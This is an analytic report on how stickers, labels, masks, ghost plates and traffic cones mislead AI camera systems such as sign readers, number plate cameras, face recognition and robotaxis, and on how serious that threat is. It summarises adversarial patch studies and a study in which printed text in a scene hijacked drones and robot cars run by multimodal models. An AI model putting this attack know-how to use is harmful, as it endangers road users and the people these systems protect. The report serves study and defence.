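# Stickers, signs, labels and masks against AI cameras: how serious the misuse threat is

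## How camera systems are misled, and what counts as low-skill

A perception system is a camera or other sensor together with the software that interprets its output. These systems read road signs and number plates, compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs, identify goods at self-checkouts and guide driverless taxis. Most now rely on deep learning, in which a model learns rules from many example images instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

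These models fail in ways that human eyesight does not. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues observed that very small changes to an image could make a vision model give a completely different answer, and other researchers later produced the same effect in the physical world. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) lists among the results spectacle frames that misled face recognition and stickers that caused errors in road sign recognition. Both manipulations change something in front of the sensor without altering the software or the image file. People also mislead cameras with ordinary things such as masks, traffic cones and swapped labels. How serious the threat is depends on how often a simple manipulation gets past the whole system, of which the model is only one part.

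### From image to action

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, describes four layers that a picture passes through. The first is the physical world, where light from everything in view reaches the lens, affected by shadows and bad weather. The second is the sensor, which turns the light into numbers. The third is an image processor, which fills in the colours, reduces noise and often crops, shrinks or compresses the picture. The fourth is the software that interprets the picture. A printed pattern has to survive the first three layers before it can affect a model, which is one reason why a pattern that works as a file may fail on paper.

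The model's output still has to be turned into an action. An object detector, which finds things like signs and pedestrians, returns a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a confidence score. The software usually drops objects that score too low. A face recognition model returns a measure of how similar two faces are.

Further software turns these outputs into behaviour. For automated cars, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes modules for perception, localisation (where the car is), planning (which path to take) and control (steering, accelerator and brakes). Some vehicles also use sensor fusion, which combines camera output with data from radar or from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Others use a single end-to-end model that goes straight from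 sensor input to steering and braking, which leaves fewer places for another component to catch an error. Face checks also have stages. CITeR (2025), a research centre for identification technology, describes a decision based on two tests, one of whether the face matches the stored reference and one of whether the sample comes from a live person.

A model can therefore make a mistake while the system still behaves correctly. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call a wrong label a model-level failure, and use "system-level failure" only when the vehicle's behaviour violates its functional or safety requirements.

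In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that fool a detector also make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They took published attacks meant to make detectors miss a stop sign, filmed the altered signs at the roadside, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with its own tracking, planning and control software. The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign in more than 70 per cent of cases, but the simulated car never ran the stop line in ten runs at each of three ordinary speeds. This is mostly because tracking software keeps a record of an object from one video frame to the next, and the detector had picked up the sign often enough on the approach for that record to exist before the car had to brake.

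The same team then redesigned the attack with the whole car in mind, and the rate of stop-sign violations in simulation rose by around 70 per cent. The gap between fooling the model and fooling the whole car therefore protects well against someone who copies a pattern from a paper, but rather poorly against specialists who study the vehicle.

The gap does not always favour the defender. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes perception errors that look harmless by the usual measures but still cause a simulated vehicle to fail. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed products with millions of users, often traced weaknesses to the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not fix them. A score for the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the danger, yet few researchers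 have studied attacks on whole systems. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found 21 papers suitable for their study of such attacks among 9,748 search results.

### Three effects and three kinds of means

A person who manipulates a scene may want any of three effects. Evasion means getting a system to miss or not recognise something. For example, people can read a ghost plate, but automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) cameras cannot read it reliably. Impersonation means getting a system to accept one person or thing as another, as when a shopper swaps a barcode and the checkout charges for a cheaper product. Obstruction means stopping a system from working, either by blocking it or by triggering its safe response. The best-known case is a traffic cone that brings a driverless taxi to a halt.

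Researchers who test road signs speak of "hiding" attacks, which are evasion, and "appearing" attacks, a form of impersonation in which a printed sheet passes for a real sign.

Obstruction differs from the other two because the system need not make a mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) makes the same distinction in computer security terms, between attacks on a system's integrity, which make it give wrong results, and attacks on its availability, which take it out of use. A taxi that stops for an unexpected object is doing what its engineers intended, so a more accurate model would not necessarily help.

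The means also fall into three kinds. An optimised pattern, or adversarial patch, is a printed pattern that somebody has computed against a model to make it misread the pattern. The stop-sign stickers in the simulation above are an example. Readable text works through the meaning of its words. A multimodal model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, may name an object after a written label attached to it. Everyday props and disguises need neither computation nor wording. The simplest is a photograph of somebody else held up to a face check.

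The same object can be used to mislead a camera system in different ways. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules an industry body uses to certify face and fingerprint checks, use the term presentation attack for showing the sensor something in order to interfere with the system. They name both impersonation and avoiding recognition as possible goals, and one mask could serve either.

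### What an attack success rate measures

Most published results are attack success rates, the share of trials in which the system made the error the tester wanted. The rate means little unless the reader knows what the tester counted as a trial. In road-sign research, a trial is often a single video frame, and the reported rate is an average over many frames. FIDO's laboratories instead count transactions, each of which may include several tries. For each kind of stand-in, they run ten transactions trying to pass as each of fifteen enrolled people, for a total of 150. If the system fails to respond, the transaction still counts as a trial but not as a success for the attacker.

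Whether an attack hides a sign or makes a false one appear matters because camera systems accumulate evidence over time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that several cars on sale store a sign as soon as the camera has recognised it once. Suppose such a car looks at a sign ten times, and a pattern hides the sign with probability 0.9 at each look, independently of the others. The pattern must succeed all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A false sign needs to register only once, so even if it registers with a probability of only 0.1 at each look, the chance that the car stores it is about 0.65. Independence is a simplification, since neighbouring video frames are similar, but repeated looks still make it harder to hide a sign and easier to make one appear. Wang and colleagues give a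 case in which a success rate of 50 per cent per frame becomes 0 per cent for hiding a sign and 100 per cent for making one appear.

Tests also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box test, the attacker has full access and can compute the pattern directly against the model. In a black-box test, the attacker doesn't know the model's inner workings, but may compute the pattern on one model and try it on another, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks are the realistic case for products on sale, since manufacturers seldom publish their models.

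Patterns tend to work less well on other models because they are computed to exploit one model's particular weaknesses. Those weaknesses depend on the model's design and training images, and a second model will share only some of them. In the 2023 simulation study, Wang and colleagues tested one pattern, supplied by its designers, on a detector of the type it was meant for. Even there it succeeded in only 5.2 per cent of cases overall, and the team suspected that the two copies of the detector had been trained differently. A commercial product also has its own camera, image processing and stored memory. These differences help to explain why patterns that succeeded 60 to 99 per cent of the time on researchers' own models succeeded only 6.67 per cent of the time overall on four cars on sale.

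An overall rate is still an average, so it can hide one product that fails every time. Transfer may also be improving. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports patterns that kept much of their effect on detectors not used to compute them, even after printing. Those were research detectors, so the result suggests better transfer between laboratory models but doesn't settle what happens in a finished product.

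### What counts as low-skill

Security evaluators already score attacks by difficulty. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, sets out the scale of a general evaluation method that gives harder attacks more points. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of several experts. Knowledge of the target runs from 0 for public information to 11 for the most closely guarded kind, and opportunity runs from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for access that is difficult to get. A low-skill manipulation scores at or near the bottom of every such scale.

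The first requirement for a low-skill method is that the person needs no understanding of machine learning and no information about the target beyond what is public. Most optimised patterns fail this requirement when somebody has to compute them from scratch. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual computation typically requires full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give.

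The money test is whether the person can manage with little cash and ordinary household equipment. Kühr and colleagues applied the car industry's security standard to published attacks, and their ratings show how much the two tests exclude together. Of six attacks that used printed images, stickers or specially made objects, they rated four as low risk and two as medium. The possible harm was often severe, but the need for inside knowledge, specialised equipment or expert skill kept the ratings down.

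Access is the test people most easily overlook. The target must be within reach of an ordinary passer-by, customer or account holder, who must be able to try often enough to succeed. FIDO assumes easy access for phones and similar devices, because an attacker can buy one and practise at home. Nobody can do that with a police camera or a driverless taxi, so attackers have to practise in public on the real thing. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even when they knew every component of the system, so a limit on failed attempts is a real obstacle. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) notes that having to be physically present also makes an attack much harder to scale. For example, a shopper with a swapped label can cheat only one till at a time.

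The closest official equivalent is FIDO's Level A, which covers attacks that a layman can prepare within a day, with standard equipment and easily obtained source material such as a photograph from social media. One harder factor is enough to move an attack up to Level B. It makes sense to apply the three tests just as strictly, so that a manipulation that fails any one of them is not low-skill. The label describes what an attempt requires, not how likely it is to succeed or how much damage it would do.

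An attack is hard to classify as low-skill or not when its pattern takes an expert to design but anyone can print it. Smartcard evaluators have faced the same problem with attack scripts published online. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) therefore scores the work of finding an attack and of carrying it out separately, then adds the two scores. FIDO does not score the phases separately, but warns that its levels may change as knowledge of an attack spreads.

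Adding the phases together suits a manufacturer who wants to know how well a chip resists a determined opponent. It is less suited to assessing misuse, because once a pattern is public, the next person only has to print it. It makes sense to treat designing a pattern as expert work and using a ready-made copy as low-skill, provided the copy works on the target unchanged. If the user has to recompute the pattern for each product, the attack requires an expert again. Whether published patterns help unskilled people therefore depends mostly on whether the patterns transfer to products they weren't designed for.

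### Where the boundary runs

A manipulation is physical if it reaches the software through the sensor, and digital if it changes the image data directly. Somebody who uploads pictures to an online service can alter every pixel or replace the picture outright. Evtimov and colleagues stress that this takes much less effort than making an object that misleads a camera. Bullwinkel and colleagues made a digital edit when they laid words over an image file to get round a model's safety training. If a model treats words on an object in the camera's view as an instruction, that is a visual prompt injection and counts as physical.

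Deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered videos of real people, can be shown to the camera or bypass it. FIDO's tests include a deepfake played on a screen in front of the camera, but leave out injection attacks, which feed false data into the system without going through the camera.

Tricks that fool people rather than machines are also a separate matter, although the same object can do both. For example, a swapped label is ordinary fraud if a cashier accepts it, but it is a physical manipulation at an unattended self-checkout, because the machine makes the error.

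## Four views of the threat

Nearly everyone who writes about these manipulations accepts that people can mislead camera systems, but writers disagree about how much it matters. Their views depend heavily on which system they have in mind. Security researchers mostly study cars and robots, police deal with number plates, and privacy campaigners think first of facial recognition in public places. Sceptics, many of them machine learning specialists, doubt that skilled attacks deserve the attention they get.

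### A general weakness, cheaply exploited

Security researchers built their case around road signs. Eykholt and colleagues reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that stickers on a real stop sign caused an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category, to label it a speed limit sign. The error persisted across widely varying distances and angles, and the team stressed the method's low cost. Later researchers moved from classifiers to object detectors and made them miss the sign entirely. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, counts such manipulation as a major threat to perception.

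The researchers argue that the weakness comes from the way these models learn, so it appears in one application after another. Multimodal models have added a new version of it because they can read. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and colleagues tested whether words placed in a scene could redirect machines controlled by such models. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, published in 2026, reports success in up to 95.5 per cent of trials with drones tracking an object, 81.8 per cent with driverless cars and 68.1 per cent with drones choosing a landing place. The team also placed printed texts in the corridors of a university building and overrode the navigation of a small robotic car. Luis Burbano, the first author, concluded that the method "could be a real threat to embodied AI", meaning AI that controls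 a physical machine.

Cardenas says a researcher's job is to "anticipate how these systems can fail or be misused" and to design defences before anyone exploits the weakness. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, since it does not depend on any recorded attack, and waiting for the first incident is a poor way to learn whether the danger is real if a wrong decision can kill someone.

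The evidence is weaker than the success rates suggest. The Santa Cruz team ran its drone tests in simulators and its main driving tests on photographs. One of its two models was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The team also used AI to optimise the texts, so designing them took some skill. Kühr and colleagues surveyed attacks on self-driving cars and found only 15 papers that included real-world testing and only seven that looked at vehicles combining several kinds of sensor.

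Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who design attacks themselves. In a talk, Carlini (2021) judged lines of research on whether they had new ideas, targeted a real system and used a realistic threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Several met only the first criterion. Researchers had become very good at producing adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, and Carlini urged them to attack real systems next.

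### The argument from the missing stop sign

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Four of the five worked at Google Brain, then Google's main deep learning group. They were criticising a large body of papers, well over fifty, that proposed defences against very small changes to images and justified the work as security. They asked whether a person with a real goal would ever choose such a change. Their treatment of the stop sign comes down to five steps:

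1. The attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. A wrong label inside the model matters only as a means to that.
2. The attacker can therefore change the sign or its surroundings in any way that works. Subtlety may sometimes help, but the goal does not require it.
3. A subtle pattern takes a lot of effort and expertise, and may fail on the system inside an actual car.
4. Covering the sign or knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle.
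5. So an attacker with this goal would choose the crude method.

They add that signs already blow over and go missing without any attacker. Self-driving cars must therefore behave safely when a sign is missing, which also protects them against anyone who removes one.

The third step has held up well, judging by the low success rates of published patterns against production cars. The fourth holds for hiding a sign, but removing a sign cannot make a car detect one that isn't there. The crude way to do that would be to put up a lifelike copy, which would also mislead human drivers. The argument shows only that the simpler of two methods works better, not that either kind of attack is rare or harmless. If a car cannot cope with a missing sign, the conclusion is rather alarming, because anybody could then carry out the attack, not just specialists.

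Gilmer and colleagues reason the same way about faces and number plates. They thought an attacker at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a disguise that also fooled the guard, and that a driver who caused a plate reader to make an error would only get the photograph sent to a human reviewer.

One member of the team, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed in part. The others held that a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between many models. A pattern that reliably misled every car of one make would be a different problem from random mistakes, even if the random mistakes were more numerous.

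### Putting a price on robustness

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) makes the sceptical case with a calculation for companies. An ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs come from attackers, and training it to resist attacks lowers its accuracy by z. The paper assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model handles attacks as well as any other input. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the hardened model's is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when z = Ap. If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, the hardened model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth having. This calculation leaves out the cost of training, which can be a hundred to over a thousand times higher for the hardened model.

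This assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which Raff and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If an error caused by an attacker is k times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even point becomes z = Akp / (1 − p + kp). If one road sign in 100,000 carries an attack and all errors are equally harmful, stopping the attacks is worth less than a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy. If each successful attack is a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary error, stopping them is worth about 0.94 points. A sceptic who focuses on how rare attacks are and a security researcher who focuses on the harm from a single crash can therefore accept the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

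Raff and colleagues also went through eight publicised cases and asked what would have stopped each one. Most could have been stopped without a hardened model. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face check and took $77 million. To prevent this, Raff and colleagues propose better identity checks, such as registration in person. They argue that wearing an obvious printed pattern to defeat face recognition shows the other side that somebody is hiding, and may draw more scrutiny than an ordinary face.

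They still advise governments, banks and suppliers of models that other companies build on to take attacks seriously now. For everyone else, they expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves.

### Would anyone notice?

The usual reply to the missing-stop-sign argument is that people notice when a sign is gone. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers resemble graffiti, which is common on road signs and which most people ignore. An altered sign might also have no effect on human drivers, so traffic would look normal while some automated cars made mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues had conceded that a less noticeable change might be easier to deny and could stay in use for longer, but they found no real case in which an attacker needed an undetectable change.

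*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) reports two user studies of attacks on systems that keep a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Participants saw the attack patterns in images and videos. More than three quarters noticed the patterns made by a simple method, and 80 per cent would have taken control of the car in response to physical patches. Some optimised patterns were nearly invisible, but these were part of a digital attack.

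The second study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), concerned objects that a car mistakes for a sign. The researchers asked people whether each object looked realistic and whether they took it for the sign. An object from earlier work looked realistic to 63 per cent of people, but 68 per cent also saw a stop sign in it, so mistaking it for one is hardly an error that only machines make. The researchers report that their own designs looked more natural.

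The reply therefore holds for some designs, and seems to hold better for those that take more expertise to make. That is little help to an unskilled person, who has to choose between an obvious change and somebody else's pattern. Both studies also asked people to look at something and judge it, which probably made them more alert than a passer-by. On a real road, someone may notice a defaced sign and do nothing. The reply needs evidence that an altered sign goes uncorrected for longer than a covered or missing one, which a survey of what people notice cannot provide. The 80 per cent figure is not reassuring for driverless taxis either, because they have nobody at the wheel to take over.

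### Common and crude

Police and government departments care less about technique, because they already have offenders to deal with. In September 2026, Ritchie reported for a British local radio station (*Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*) that the Department for Transport was funding a new team to pursue illegal plates nationwide, targeting organised crime gangs and drivers who dodge fines. The same month, Jervis reported in the motoring magazine *Auto Express* (*New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic*) that up to one in 15 cars had plates that evade ANPR.

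The strongest point in favour of this view is that the offenders gain something every time. A driver whose plate the cameras cannot read saves a fine or a charge on each journey, whereas somebody who sabotages a road sign gets no money from it. Similarly, a shopper at an unattended self-checkout pays less each time a swapped label works. Offenders with such motives have little reason to learn machine learning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the more general point that actual attackers rely on simple tactics. The title refers to the calculation that produces an optimised pattern.

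Police and sceptics thus agree that crude means are enough. For that reason, Raff and colleagues argue against spending money on hardened models, while the police argue for funding enforcement.

Ghost plates also complicate the sceptics' account. Gilmer and colleagues expected drivers to prefer methods that would defeat human reviewers too, though they recognised that a driver might want the plate to look normal if the police pulled the car over. A ghost plate does look normal to an officer, so it gives the driver the deniability that researchers sought with carefully designed stickers, and it takes no expertise to use.

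This view is weakest in its figures. A new police team shows that ministers consider the problem serious, but not how common it is. "Up to one in 15" is an upper estimate. A plate can also be illegal without defeating any camera, so counting illegal plates doesn't measure successful evasions.

### Evasion and obstruction as resistance

Privacy campaigners and some protesters would not call all of this misuse, and their clearest case is masks at demonstrations. When British police announced that they would use live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist, at protests on 16 May 2026, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2026) called it "a frightening escalation". Jake Hurfurt, its head of research, argued that "a biometric identity check cannot become a prerequisite for free speech". On this view, a mask restores the anonymity that marchers had before these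 cameras were used.

The argument came up repeatedly while Parliament was considering a ban on concealing one's identity at certain protests. Big Brother Watch warned in its *Crime and Policing Bill Report Stage Briefing* (2026) that the ban would endanger safe and free protest, especially as police use of facial recognition grew. Lord Strasburger, who chairs the group, told the House of Lords it was vital that people could stay anonymous at protests. In the speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), he compared the current use of facial recognition to "the Wild West".

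Protesters give more personal reasons. *Protest rights*, a campaign page from the human rights organisation Liberty, quotes one who covers up for fear of prosecution for "repeat protesting", a fear that police facial recognition makes worse. Another wants protection from infection as well as from the cameras. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, start from a similar complaint, that people under surveillance cannot prevent the recording. They found that some disguises requiring no computing knowledge worked in their tests.

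The ban came into force on 29 June 2026. Liberty's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that a police inspector can designate an area where a protest may take place and is likely to involve offences, and that anyone who conceals their identity there risks a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. Liberty gives the maximum length of a designation as 24 hours, but the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives it as 48 hours.

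The government justifies the law on grounds other than facial recognition. Police could already order people to remove masks, but, according to the factsheet, a person could comply, walk to another area and put the mask back on. In written evidence to Parliament, the Home Office cited concerns that some protesters covered their faces to avoid being identified while committing offences. Both sides accept that people may wear masks for health, religious or work reasons, but Liberty objects that these reasons are only a defence, which a person may have to prove after an arrest. The law also makes no exception for people who have committed no other offence and do not want a camera to recognise them, which is the case the campaigners care about most.

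Obstruction of driverless taxis raises a different problem. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel published a video of people disabling the cars with traffic cones, a week before the state regulator was due to vote on expanding the service. The group accused the companies of blocking buses and emergency vehicles and adding to traffic. In a later post, it complained that reporters were ignoring its main concern, that a network of self-driving cars is "a city-wide surveillance network under corporate control". In KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, one activist said they wanted regulators to listen to the people affected.

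Wearing a mask does not obstruct anyone else, but a disabled taxi can block the road until a technician arrives, so the tactic can cause the same obstruction the group complained about. Its defenders can answer that they meant the disruption to be brief and public, and that they had no vote on whether the cars came to their streets.

Those who have to respond to the threat disagree about how serious it is. In Denver in November 2026, a man was trapping Waymo taxis with cones and throwing eggs at them. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the district attorney's office saw no crime because there was no damage, although it was collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo put its losses at about $2,000 and called vandalism of any kind unacceptable. Nobody knows the man's motive, so the case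 cannot be counted as political protest. It shows how hard it is to tell resistance from nuisance from the act alone.

### Where the views part

Attacks developed in the laboratory sometimes work on commercial products. Wang and colleagues found that existing patterns could defeat a particular function of one car on sale every time, although the success rate across all the cars was low. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) found similarly mixed results in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, for which they surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six of the most studied kinds of attack were relevant to systems in use, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than companies allow, including far more attempts at testing the model.

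Whether crude methods are enough depends heavily on who is watching. A disguise worn past a guard has to fool a person as well as the software, and a repair crew may soon fix a covered sign. At an unattended checkout or an automatic number plate camera, an attacker may only have to fool the machine. Attackers have the most reason to use skilled, inconspicuous patterns where people are present and only the machine needs to make a mistake.

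How often misuse happens and how much harm it does are separate questions. Number plate evasion may be frequent but do little harm each time, while a car that ignores a stop sign because of a sticker may be very rare but kill someone. Police figures don't measure the second danger, and laboratory studies give little indication of how often either occurs. A short list of recorded attacks may not mean that attacks are rare, because there may be no sign that a camera missed something.

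These views lead to different answers about who is responsible for the harm. The British government holds the person who hides their face responsible, while Safe Street Rebel blames companies and the regulators that license them. Gilmer and colleagues' argument suggests that the manufacturer is responsible, since a car that becomes dangerous when a sign falls down was already unsafe. Raff and colleagues note that when somebody deliberately misleads a system, existing law offers some recourse but does not make clear who is liable.

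## Whether altered road signs mislead cars on sale

Researchers and sceptics have argued mostly about road signs, and altered signs have now been tested on cars that anyone can buy. Traffic sign recognition uses a car's camera to read road signs, then shows them to the driver or acts on them. Wang and colleagues report that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offered it in 2023, and they tested four cars that had it. Before that, researchers had mostly altered signs to mislead models they had trained or downloaded themselves.

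### From research models to a test track

The best-known sticker experiment dates from 2017. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* reports that stickers on a real stop sign made the models give the team's chosen wrong label to every picture from stationary tests and to 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. The team built the models itself, had full access to them, and cropped each picture to the sign before running a model on it.

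Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) soon objected to that last step. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran two widely used object detectors on the sticker team's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A classifier receives a picture that the sign nearly fills, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and the box it draws is seldom exact. To fool a detector, a pattern must therefore still work at many sizes, angles and offsets. Lu and colleagues thought that nobody had yet fooled a detector, but they did not think detectors were immune. The sticker team soon extended its method to a detector, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, dealt directly with attacks on detectors.

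For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a car electronics supplier, computed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs. They screened the designs, printed a selection at full size and drove a car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40 per cent of the printed signs misled the car's sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap. The 40 per cent applies only to designs that had survived the screening, so it is a poor guide to how often a pattern picked at random would work. The team counted it as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute, and as a failure when the car ignored the altered sign.

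McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test in which an altered sign changed what a car did as well as what it displayed. The security company's researchers first misled the cameras of two 2016 Tesla models with computer-generated stickers, then tried using fewer and fewer. Eventually a single small piece of tape made the camera read a speed limit 50 mph above the real one. Many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been altered. In a drive with cruise control on, the car began to accelerate towards the false limit, and the driver braked well before reaching it. The car apparently accelerated only if the driver had switched on cruise control in a particular way.

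The taped sign needed no computation, so it is closer to a low-skill manipulation than anything else in this line of research. However, it took specialists to find it, in an 18-month project. A 2020 car with the latest version of the camera did not make the error, although McAfee called its test of that car very limited.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

Each of these tests covered at most one make of car, so it remained unclear whether published patterns work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues presented the first larger test in February 2025. They chose the three published methods whose designers had shown that a printed pattern could hide a sign from a model other than the one used to compute the pattern. None of the designers had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the methods with their advice. On research models, two of the copies did about as well as the originals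 and the third did better.

The team used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. It computed each method's pattern on two research detectors, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from brands among the 15 best sellers in the United States. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, so testing six patterns on each of these five functions made 30 combinations.

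The researchers put the signs on the roof of a car park, drove each car past every sign three times, and watched its display. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver would need it. That is before the car passes a stop sign, but just as it passes a speed limit sign, because the new limit applies from there on. With unaltered signs, every car showed the right sign every time.

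| Car | Sign | Keeps the sign in memory | Patterns that worked (of 6) | Runs in which the sign stayed hidden (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. That is six successes in 90 runs, or 6.67 per cent. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for their patterns on unfamiliar models.

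The published rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8 per cent, had misled a commercial car in its designers' own test, but it failed on all four cars in this one. No car had anything like a 6.67 per cent chance of missing a sign. One function missed the stop sign every time with two of the patterns, and everything else worked normally. The car with that function read all the altered speed limit signs correctly.

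Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four and listed the fifth to conceal which four it had tested. The estimate also holds only if all of a brand's models use the same sign reader.

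In presenting the findings, UC Irvine (2025) instead stressed that sticker attacks are cheap and easy. Ningfei Wang, the lead author, said that anyone with common programming tools, a suitable computer and a colour printer could make the patterns. That is true, but making a pattern that works on a given car is much harder. A team of specialists who had consulted the original designers got two of 30 combinations to work.

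### How a car keeps a sign in memory

Wang's team thinks one reason for the low success rate is a design it calls spatial memorisation. A car with this design stores the type and position of each sign it detects until it has passed that position. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps its record of an object for less than three seconds.

The researchers used unaltered signs to test whether cars keep responding to a sign after it is gone. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds, and the fourth never did.

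Hiding a sign is harder when the car remembers signs it has detected, because the pattern has to work at every moment when the car could otherwise detect and store the sign. If the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is the product of the probabilities at each moment. A pattern that works with a probability of 0.9 at each of ten moments therefore hides the sign only about 35 per cent of the time. Over ten moments, the pattern would need a probability of about 0.933 at each for an even chance of hiding the sign, and about 0.99 for a 90 per cent chance.

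If the attack instead either worked at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the sign would stay hidden 90 per cent of the time. With partial dependence between the moments, the figure lies between 35 and 90 per cent.

Wang and colleagues calculate the number of moments as d / (v × t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a detection. They used this formula to rescore the three methods on research detectors, with printed signs measured outdoors over a range of 30 metres. When the attacker had full access to the model, the sign stayed hidden in an average of 47.5 to 87.1 per cent of frames, depending on the method. After accounting for memory, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach fell to between 5.2 and 45.1 per cent. On six models not used to compute the patterns, accounting for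 memory lowered the average from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent.

Averages are misleading here. One pattern hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10 per cent of frames at between five and ten metres. Its average of 56.8 per cent makes it look fairly effective, but a car that remembers signs would nearly always have stored this one before reaching it.

A false sign needs to register only once, so the chance that the car stores it is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ, where f is the chance that the car detects it at each of m moments. Wang's team calculated that one method had a 12.4 per cent chance of hiding a stop sign from an unfamiliar model and a 64.2 per cent chance of making a false one appear. Success rates for single frames had suggested that hiding was easier. In the university's announcement, Wang said that the memory design makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we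 expected". That conclusion came from research models and the formula, because the team tested only hiding on the four cars.

### Does memory explain the failures?

The test results give this explanation little support. If memory were the main obstacle, the car without it should have been the easiest to mislead, but none of the six patterns hid the stop sign from that car in any run, and the only car that missed a stop sign had memory.

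The second of these facts is consistent with the formula. Memory makes patterns that work most of the time less effective, but it does nothing against a pattern that works at every look, because multiplying by one changes nothing. The two successful patterns may have been that reliable against that particular sign reader. But the formula can't explain why the car without memory read every altered sign. The simplest explanation is that the patterns did not transfer to its model, and the same could be true of the other two cars and of the speed limit function on the car that missed the stop sign. Someone watching the dashboard can't tell whether a pattern never worked or worked at nine looks out of ten.

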